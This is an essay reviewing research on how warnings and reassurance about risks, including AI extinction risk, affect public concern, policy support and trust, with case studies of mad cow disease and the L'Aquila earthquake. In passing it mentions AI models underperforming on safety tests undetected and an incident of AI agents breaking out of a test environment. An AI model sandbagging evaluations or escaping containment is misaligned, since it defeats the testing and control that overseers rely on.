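Even in health communication, researchers still dispute whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who think fear appeals succeed only in rare cases and otherwise make people defensive. One problem is that behaviour is harder to measure than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear often improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study had checked whether people got vaccinated, and in it, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Albarracín advised against using fear alone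 and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

### Warnings about AI raise concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI risk messages, three online studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, present harms such as biased decisions, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines.

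Reading a few headlines about existential risk from AI can slightly raise perceived risk. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

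Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics claim. They found no consistent evidence for this. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

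In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people are "much more worried about present risks". This is true of likelihood, but participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments also can't rule out distraction within institutions. If a parliamentary committee spends its only afternoon on AI discussing extinction, it has no time left for biased hiring software, even if every member still cares about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulatory attention. Another weakness, which Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge, is that the capability question mixed up how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. They added separate questions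 in the later experiments.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts, giving 97 Americans extracts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, especially for the first, where the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, so the texts didn't turn them against AI in every respect.

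Hou and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI. With only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a small change. The researchers also compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and some questions differed before and after, which could affect the results.

Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some with human terms such as "think" and "make decisions" and some without. The terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions. In this study at least, the information about danger in a text affected opinions more than the use of human terms.

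### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer message. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 on why superhuman AI might kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

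The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The median moved further, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, because people chose from seven ranges and a few changes near the middle were enough to move it into the next one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change theirs.

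People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show that experts become less worried after such a talk. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only at the end, so an hour with a specialist could have changed how people rated their own knowledge.

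The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were already ten times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study. It had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction.

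Confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and felt clearer about the subject. They may be right, but hearing one side argued well can also make people more confident. None of these experiments shows that a message made people's estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the correct answer, so a higher average estimate after a warning is evidence only that the warning was persuasive.

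### Fear, hope and support for rules

A person can become more worried about AI without supporting any particular policy. Johanna Roniger examined the two separately in her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained how misuse or loss of control of AI could lead to catastrophe. One focused on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

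The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers had more faith that regulation would work, which fits Witte's theory well. But the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so an automatic summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum overstated the result by saying that hope created greater support. A study with about 300 people in each group would often fail to detect a real difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

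The fearful article, however, had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause, plausibly because those who believe the problem is being solved see less need to stop.

Roniger acknowledges that she tested many things without firm hypotheses and was unsure which statistical methods to use. She also used only one article of each type, so any difference between them could come from something other than the emotion, such as a particularly good example.

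*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) gives another reason why people can be concerned about AI without supporting policies to address it. In European survey data, support for legal requirements on AI was strongly correlated with whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. Someone who is terrified of AI but trusts the current rules may see no need for more. The correlation doesn't show that telling people about gaps in the law would change their minds, though this would be worth testing.

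### Existential risk comes last in a contest

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. There were 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four of them, and people picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times on average.

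Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. The researchers concluded that campaigners should begin with everyday harms and then connect them to rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

However, the method measures only relative preference, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, one about children would persuade 11, and one about extinction would persuade 10. Extinction would come last even though it was nearly as effective as the others. It would also come last if the figures were 12, 11 and zero. The study can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it had no control group and did not count signatures.

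Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the overall result for the mental health category. A different message about extinction might have done much better or worse.

People can still respond to messages about catastrophic risk. Of the six themes, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, inequality and mental health. An AI-assisted chemical or biological attack could easily kill enough people to count as a catastrophe, but people already know what such weapons do. This suggests that being abstract hurt the extinction messages more than the scale of the harm did.

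Another explanation, from Trippenbach and colleagues, is that people avoid reminders of death. It comes from terror management theory, which says that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In the 2015 meta-analysis, 89 studies used messages that mentioned death, and they supported none of the three predictions that Tannenbaum and colleagues took from the theory. Those predictions were about other details, such as whether the recommended behaviour was good for people's self-esteem, so the explanation could still be right for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they have no direct evidence for it.

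### Concern, support and action

These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. A message might raise someone's worry about extinction from three out of ten to four when their worry about jobs is already at eight. That message would have worked in an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, but it would lose to almost any message about jobs in a contest like Trippenbach's.

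| Study | Concern or perceived risk | Support for a policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose slightly | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Hou and colleagues | Rose on some questions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares | Rose, mostly among newcomers | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
| Victim stories | Rose, more with a single victim | Not reported | Not reported |
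| Roniger | Rose most after the fearful article | Rose for regulation after all three articles, and most for a pause after the fearful one | Intentions to read and talk about AI risk rose slightly after the fearful and hopeful articles |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | People chose extinction messages least often as a reason to act |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, on other risks | Both risks felt closer | Rose clearly for satellites, weakly for science funding | Willingness to oppose cuts rose for satellites |

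The evidence gets weaker from the first column to the last. Several studies found that warnings raise concern. Only Roniger's study compares how different AI warnings affect support for specific policies. The last column reports only what people said they would do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition, but their article focuses on perceptions.

A communicator therefore has to decide which result they want. Fear seems to be the most reliable way to raise concern. Someone who wants support for a regulator should probably also explain why regulation could work, which takes little effort and fits both Roniger's results and the older research on health. These findings don't settle whether it is right to choose an emotion for its effect on the audience.

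### Anxiety, fatalism and fatigue

A frightening message could persuade people and still harm them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals don't backfire, by which they meant that such messages did not push attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the wrong direction. A warning that led someone to sign a petition and then kept them awake for a month would count as a success by this measure, so the finding is not reassuring about anxiety.

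None of the AI studies in the table reported whether people slept badly, felt persistently anxious or stopped making plans. Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that uncertainty about humanity's future adds to a general sense of overload, which could make people anxious and less able to act together. This is plausible, especially for people who read about AI every day. But the paper doesn't test alarming messages, so it can't show how common the problem is.

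There is some indirect evidence on fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study had less confidence in safety testing after reading about severe dangers. That might have been reasonable, since even OpenAI admits that its best model can sometimes underperform on tests without being detected. But Witte's theory suggests that some people will give up if they lose faith in testing and hear of no other remedy.

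The other evidence points mildly in the opposite direction. Roniger's readers became slightly more willing to learn about AI risk and discuss it, even after the fearful article. At the Harvard event, attendees' estimates of the risk rose, as did their support for making it a global priority. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk, at least, can think disaster is likely and still want to prevent it.

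An average can also hide a minority who react badly. If 30 out of 100 readers become more willing to act and 10 decide never to read about AI again, the average still looks positive. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and a colleague found both good and bad reactions to fear, with the bad ones including defensive avoidance and resistance to the message.

Experiments probably underestimate how often people avoid frightening messages, because researchers pay participants to read to the end. At home, the same people could close an article after the headline. Hou and colleagues, for example, paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

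Fatigue is the least tested of these drawbacks. It would come from repeated warnings, but the AI studies tested reactions to a single reading session or event. A fifth warning might have less effect than the first because people are tired of the subject, or more effect because they have started to believe it. Amodei's September and November essays may have had different effects on someone who read both, but we can't tell from any experiment how those effects differed.

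None of these AI studies has shown that a change in perceived risk lasts, because they measured it immediately after people finished reading or at the end of the event. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when AI experts published their statement on extinction in May 2023, but were otherwise very low. This suggests that most people's interest was brief, but their beliefs may not have changed back, because someone can remain worried without searching again.

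A good test would give some people a warning, others the same warning with a credible account of what could be done, and a third group neither. A month later, it would measure their beliefs, anxiety and whether they had contacted a politician. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect as large as the average in the 2015 meta-analysis would take about 190 people per group, or about 750 if the effect had faded by half. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people for that in 2024, and could have learned much more about lasting effects by sending another questionnaire a month later.

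## What reassurance does

Most of those experiments tested warnings, but officials and companies often want to calm people down. The best evidence on how reassurance can go wrong comes from history, particularly from a cattle disease in Britain and an earthquake in Italy.

### When it is right to reassure people

Some reassurance is based on good evidence. In 1998 a British doctor, Andrew Wakefield, suggested that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Four years later, Danish researchers who had followed 537,303 children found that autism was no more common among those who had received it. Doctors were right to calm parents with this result, because a study of that size would almost certainly have revealed a large effect. A clean result from a safety test is much weaker evidence when an AI model can underperform on purpose, because the test could easily miss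 the danger.

Other reassurance consists of telling people what is being done to protect them. A water company that finds bacteria in a reservoir might announce that it has closed the reservoir and that lorries will bring bottled water by six o'clock. The company is right to announce this if it has taken these steps, they are likely to work, and it also mentions any remaining risk, such as the risk to people who drank tap water that morning.

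Reassurance can also hide doubt by leaving out the reasons the speaker might be wrong. Speakers often do this by saying that there is "no evidence" of harm. If a disease takes ten years to cause symptoms, that statement is true and sounds comforting in the third year, but the absence of patients by then is almost no evidence of safety.

### Mad cow disease

In November 1986, British government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE. It spread because cattle were eating feed that contained the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. Scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had been around for more than two centuries without any sign that it harmed people, and officials hoped BSE would be the same.

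Ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about BSE's risk to human health, but they didn't tell the public, a later agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told Parliament (Hansard, 2001). In 1989, a group of experts led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged the risk to people to be remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years, officials quoted the judgement that the risk was remote and mostly forgot the warning that came with it.

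In November 1989 the government banned the use of cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal in human food, since these parts were the most likely to carry the infection. In May 1990, vets reported that a cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species, as scrapie apparently had not. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. In 1994 another minister, John Redwood, told Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children, including patients in hospital".

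On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that scientists had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease that usually affects older people. All ten patients were under 42. Dorrell said there was still no proof that people could catch BSE from beef, but the government's advisory committee thought exposure before the 1989 ban was the most likely explanation (Hansard, 1996). He also said the risk from eating beef was now likely to be "extremely small", and that the chief medical officer would go on eating it.

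Dorrell was asked whether children were at greater risk. He said there was no evidence of this, but that he had asked the committee to give specific advice after its weekend meeting. He spoke on a Wednesday, so parents had to decide what to feed their children for several days before the advice came. His statement was otherwise fairly candid. He distinguished the likely explanation from a proven one, released the committee's advice the same day and admitted that one important question was still open.

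But by then ministers had been saying for years that beef was safe. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, said there had been "too much reassurance and too little action", and pointed out that local authorities were already taking beef off school menus. Another MP asked whether the earlier advice had ruled out any possibility of BSE entering the human food chain. Dorrell replied that the advisers had always said there was no evidence of a link, and that the government had introduced controls in case there was one. This is a reasonable defence of the advisers, but a shopper who had heard Redwood would not have guessed that the government was guarding against a fatal disease in humans.

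Five days later, Dorrell told Parliament that the committee could not confirm a causal link but still thought it the most likely explanation (Hansard, 1996). By then some European countries had banned British beef products, which the government called unjustified (Hansard, 1996). Two days later, the European Union stopped all British beef exports, and beef sales in Britain initially fell by about 40%. The collapse officials had hoped to prevent came anyway, though nobody can know how shoppers would have reacted to an honest warning in 1988.

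The new disease, variant CJD, killed 165 people in Britain from 1995 to 2008, with a peak of 28 deaths in 2000, according to the yearly figures in NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025). Very few have died of it since.

### A mistake without a lie

A public inquiry into BSE, led by Lord Phillips, published its report in October 2000. Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) records Brown reading out its main conclusions. The inquiry found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry concluded that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. When the government announced a probable link between BSE and human disease, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it said about risk.

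People can mislead others without saying anything they believe to be false. The Independent reported Phillips as saying that the government's constant reassurances had misled the public, and his inquiry described the aim of the government's presentation as "sedation". Many officials could see that a risk to humans was possible, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", and they conveyed that confidence to the public without mentioning the possible risk.

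The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* said the campaign was meant to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. The inquiry, however, found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Both accounts could be right, because a minister who is sure beef is safe will see no conflict between calming shoppers and protecting farmers.

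Reassurance can increase the danger itself. The inquiry found that the government had not told the people who enforced the offal rules that human lives might be at stake, and that the widespread belief that BSE was harmless to humans made enforcement less rigorous. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard a minister say that anyone could eat beef safely would have had little reason to check for every piece of spinal cord. These findings have had less attention than the inquiry's verdict on the reassurance campaign, but they may matter more for safety.

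The inquiry said that its lessons about reassurance relied on hindsight, and that nobody should be criticised for following the general approach. That is fair to anyone who thought in 1989 that the risk was small. But it takes no hindsight to see that the public should have heard Southwood's caveat, because he had published it that year.

The officials were roughly right that the risk to any one person was remote. Britain had about 58 million people, most of whom ate beef, and fewer than 200 have died of the disease, or about three in every million. But officials had too little evidence to know this at the time, and they had let "the risk is remote" become "beef is safe". When people learned that the risk was not zero, the government could no longer persuade them that it was small.

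The inquiry advised expert committees not to weaken their assessments for fear of alarming the public. The government set up a Food Standards Agency, which meets in public and publishes its advice to ministers, and appointed consumer representatives to scientific committees. These reforms make it harder for a minister to call something "safe" when advisers called the risk "remote", because anyone can compare the minister's words with the advice.

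### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, months of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, Italy, while a technician made unofficial predictions of a large one. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department held a meeting of leading earthquake experts in the city. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

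This was scientifically wrong because an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few months of small tremors make almost no difference. In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims usually went outdoors after a strong tremor but stayed inside that night because of what officials had said.

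In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given false reassurance. Many scientists protested, mistakenly believing that Italy was punishing the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

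The appeal outcome seems broadly right, because it was De Bernardinis who made the false claim about energy, and he made it before the experts met. But the experts could have corrected him in public and didn't. Anyone who advises a government or an AI company could face the same situation when a spokesperson simplifies their findings.

Officials could have described the risk accurately without ordering an evacuation. An international commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster explained that a swarm of tremors can greatly increase the chance of a large earthquake, though it usually remains below 1% a day. Officials could have said this, added that they could not rule out a large earthquake, and told people in old stone houses what to do if they felt a strong tremor.

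### Does the public panic?

Officials in both countries wanted to prevent an overreaction. In the 1950s the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began to study how people behave in disasters, and he and his colleagues collected evidence from fires, floods, explosions and earthquakes for decades. They found that panic, meaning wild flight with no thought for others, is rare. It mainly happens when people believe that the last way out is closing and that nobody will help them. Most people look for information, stay with their family or friends and help strangers.

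The evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 is a well-documented example. More than 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many were frightened, but they walked down the stairs in reasonable order and some stopped to help others.

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority may fear that the public will panic, may cause panic, and may themselves panic. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for instance, officials believed exaggerated reports of violence and moved police from rescuing people to stopping looters. Leaders who fear a mob may also withhold information that people need, and people may become more frightened because they can tell that someone is hiding something.

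Officials can still have reason to worry about how the public will respond. This research mostly concerns people in immediate physical danger, while British ministers were worried that shoppers would stop buying beef. Shoppers who bought chicken instead were not panicking in Quarantelli's sense. They were taking a sensible precaution that cost each household little, even though it ruined some farmers. A bank run is similar, because each customer has a good reason to withdraw their money, and together they can destroy a sound bank. A frightening statement about AI could likewise lead a hospital to switch off diagnostic software that was saving lives. Officials can reasonably want to avoid such outcomes, but they would then have to argue that a particular response would do more harm than good, instead of assuming that the public can't cope with the facts.

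### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how each of 45 pieces of news would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up, reduced trust far more than good news increased it. He thought this was partly because bad news tends to be a definite event, such as an accident, while good news is often only the absence of one. People also tend to find bad news more believable, and those who distrust an organisation avoid contact that might change their minds about it.

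In Slovic's study, news of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant raised trust considerably. Managers can easily promise to be careful, but a board like this could stop them. If the result applies to AI, a company would gain more trust by giving outsiders the power to halt a training run than by publishing another statement of its values.

Other researchers have found that the imbalance is less general than Slovic suggested. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with strong views mostly interpreted the news to fit what they already thought. The imbalance was clearest among people without strong views. Mathew White and Richard Eiser pointed out that Slovic's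 bad news was often a concrete event and his good news a general policy, which could explain some of the difference.

In all of these studies, people were asked how imaginary or general news would affect their trust, so the results don't show how fast trust actually falls or recovers. They suggest that false reassurance is most damaging among people who haven't made up their minds, since those who already think AI companies are reckless have little trust left to lose.

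### The price of being wrong

A simple calculation shows why a confident reassurance can be a bad bet even when the danger is unlikely. Forecasters sometimes measure accuracy with the logarithmic score, a penalty that depends on how much probability someone gave to what happened:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower penalty is better. Suppose one official puts the chance of some harm at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If the harm occurs, the first official's penalty is −ln(0.01), or 4.61. If it doesn't, the penalty is −ln(0.99), or 0.01. The table compares the two officials, and its last two columns show their average penalties if the true chance is 5% or 10%.

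| Stated chance | Harm occurs | No harm | Average, true chance 5% | Average, true chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The official who says 20% pays about 0.21 more whenever nothing happens, but saves about 3 when something does. One false reassurance therefore costs as much as 14 overstatements. If p is the true chance, the two officials do equally well on average when:

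p × 2.996 = (1 − p) × 0.213

p ≈ 0.066

If the true chance is above about 6.6%, an official who says 20% scores better on average than one who says 1%, even though 6.6% is much closer to 1%. This is no reason to exaggerate, because the logarithmic score gives the lowest average penalty to a forecaster who states the true chance. If that chance is 5%, an official who says 5% has an average penalty of 0.20, which is lower than the penalty for saying either 1% or 20%.

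Public trust may not work like this. Few people remember the exact figure an official gave, and many will judge whether the official seemed honest, acted quickly and apologised. An official who says that something is perfectly safe gives harm a probability of zero, which carries an infinite penalty if harm occurs, but British shoppers returned to beef within a few years. If an official warns of a 20% risk and precautions prevent the harm, people may conclude that there was never any danger and that the warning was a mistake.

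If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to lose trust in an official who had put the chance at 1%, so the official would never incur the penalty of 4.61. An official who cared only about keeping the public's trust would therefore do best to say that extinction was very unlikely, whatever the evidence. Fear of losing trust can discourage false reassurance about smaller disasters, but not about extinction.

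### False alarms

Warnings that turn out to be wrong also damage trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than expected in parts of the United States where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, probably because some residents had stopped taking shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that unnecessary hurricane evacuations in South Carolina had little effect on whether most residents planned to leave next time. People may forgive a false alarm if they can see that the storm was real and changed course.

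Needless fear can harm people directly too. In October 1995, British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. The finding was true, but the public mostly heard that the risk had doubled, and many women stopped taking the pill. By one estimate, there were about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy itself carries a higher risk of clots than the pills did.

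A candid government might have had a similar problem with BSE. In 2000, epidemiologists calculated that variant CJD could eventually kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain. The range was so wide because nobody knew how many people were already infected, and the disease could take decades to appear. A minister who had mentioned only the upper figure would have terrified millions of people who were never going to fall ill, and would now look foolish. Giving both figures and explaining the uncertainty would have been accurate.

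The risk of false alarms is therefore a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but a weak reason to hide doubt. If people are told that a danger is possible but unlikely, and nothing happens, the warning was not a false alarm. They may still see it as one, and experiments on admitting uncertainty give some evidence on whether they do.

### From beef to AI

Several features of the BSE case apply to AI. Officials had to speak before they had decisive evidence, and they were strongly tempted to treat a lack of proven harm as proof of safety. The ministry responsible for protecting consumers from BSE also looked after the beef industry, and governments that want AI investment have a similar conflict when they assess AI's dangers. Reassurance could weaken precautions at an AI company as it did in slaughterhouses. An engineer who believes loss of control is a fantasy, for example, may be slow to investigate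 a strange entry in a log.

BSE and AI risk also differ greatly. People worried about BSE could stop eating beef, but nobody can avoid an escaped AI system by changing what they buy. According to Brown, the British government derided scientists who disagreed with it about BSE. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from AI companies themselves, so officials would find them harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders, but easier to dismiss as marketing.

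The evidence on BSE also improved quickly, which evidence on AI might not. Ten cases of variant CJD were enough for scientists to suspect a link to BSE, and within about 18 months, experiments on mice had shown that the same infectious agent caused both diseases. The government could then correct itself while the number of deaths was still small. Some AI disasters might allow time for this, but a sudden loss of control might not. Officials would then have to change their minds on weaker evidence, such as a break-in that did limited damage.

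The death of a cat in 1990 undermined one of the main reasons for thinking that people couldn't catch BSE, though it didn't prove that they could. The right response was to tell people that this reason was now weaker. Similarly, the Hugging Face break-in doesn't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, but an official who used to say that AI agents could not get out of a company's test environment should now tell the public that this reassurance no longer holds.

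## What candour about uncertainty does to trust

An official who withdraws a reassurance has to admit doubt, and many experts fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Researchers have tested this fear in experiments with tens of thousands of people, mostly using economic statistics and facts about COVID-19.

### An imprecise number, weak evidence and disagreement

A communicator can admit at least three different things about a risk. The figures in these examples are made up.

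- An imprecise number: "We put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 6%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 15%."
- Weak evidence: "The 6% is our staff's judgment, because no such catastrophe has happened and our tests can miss a model that underperforms on purpose."
- Expert disagreement: "Some experts outside our company think the chance is close to zero, and others think disaster is almost certain."

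Someone who heard only the first sentence might think that the company had measured the risk. Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022), in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, use two imaginary treatments to explain the problem. Each seems to help about half of patients. Honest trials of the first treatment agree closely, with 45–55% of patients benefiting. Trials of the second give results from 30% to 70%, nobody can inspect the data, and researchers may have left some trials unpublished. A patient can use the 50% figure to decide about the first treatment, but doesn't know how far to trust even the range for the second.

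Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are like the second treatment. A range alone would make them look like the first.

### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiments on imprecise numbers, four of which were run online with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

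The researchers asked people separately whether they trusted the number and whether they trusted those who produced it. The table combines the results of the four experiments and gives the differences in trust, in standard deviations, relative to people who read nothing about uncertainty.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A figure with a range | Fell by 0.15 | Hardly changed |
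| A figure with a vague sentence about uncertainty | Fell by 0.55 | Fell by 0.21 |

People are often right to trust a number less after learning that it is imprecise. In the third experiment, some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and others read that the true fall could be anything from 17,000 to 215,000. The second group had good reason to rely less on the 116,000, but not to think worse of the statisticians, who had told them more. Communicators should therefore worry mainly about the last column, where the range barely reduced trust.

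Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a numerical range sounds precise enough to stop people from taking an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. If the uncertainty is stated vaguely, readers can't tell whether the figure is wrong by 1% or by half. Adding a single hedging word doesn't work either, because people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the number was as certain as people who read "116,000" did.

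Surprisingly, doubling the width of the range did not make participants think the number was more uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. People reading about AI may likewise not notice that "2% to 15%" is a very wide range unless the writer tells them.

The researchers also tested a politically contested number, net migration from the European Union to Britain. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figure and its source less, but they reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

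In October 2019 the team repeated the test on the live BBC News website, in an article on British unemployment. Readers saw one of three versions at random, which said the rate had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Of the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less. This is better evidence than a test with a made-up article, but the readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average, and people could react differently to a company they distrust.

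### Ranges in a pandemic

Unemployment figures rarely frighten people, so it matters whether the result also holds for a deadly disease. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this on 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw a range from 10% to 34%, and another read that the percentage was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

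The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the people behind it. Vague statements of uncertainty could lower both. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about either current or projected deaths, and a range again made very little difference to trust. The projected deaths make that study more relevant to AI, because a catastrophe from AI also lies in the future.

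The evidence on forecasts is not entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range had less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number did. The study concluded that a range may be more honest but reduces public confidence.

### Informing people or persuading them

Communicators usually give a number alongside reasons for doing something, and a candid message also has to include the reasons against. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared ordinary persuasive messages with versions that followed five rules: inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and harms without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

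In April 2021, researchers recruited 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, which called the vaccines safe and effective. Others read a longer, balanced version that presented vaccination as a personal choice and described side effects and uncertainties. Average trust in the information was 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to get vaccinated didn't differ significantly either.

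The averages combine groups that reacted differently. People who doubted that the vaccines were safe and effective found the balanced text more trustworthy than the persuasive one, and it made them less angry. Only the most enthusiastic 14% of participants trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and they trusted both a great deal. Balance therefore seems to help communicators more when they address doubters than when they address supporters.

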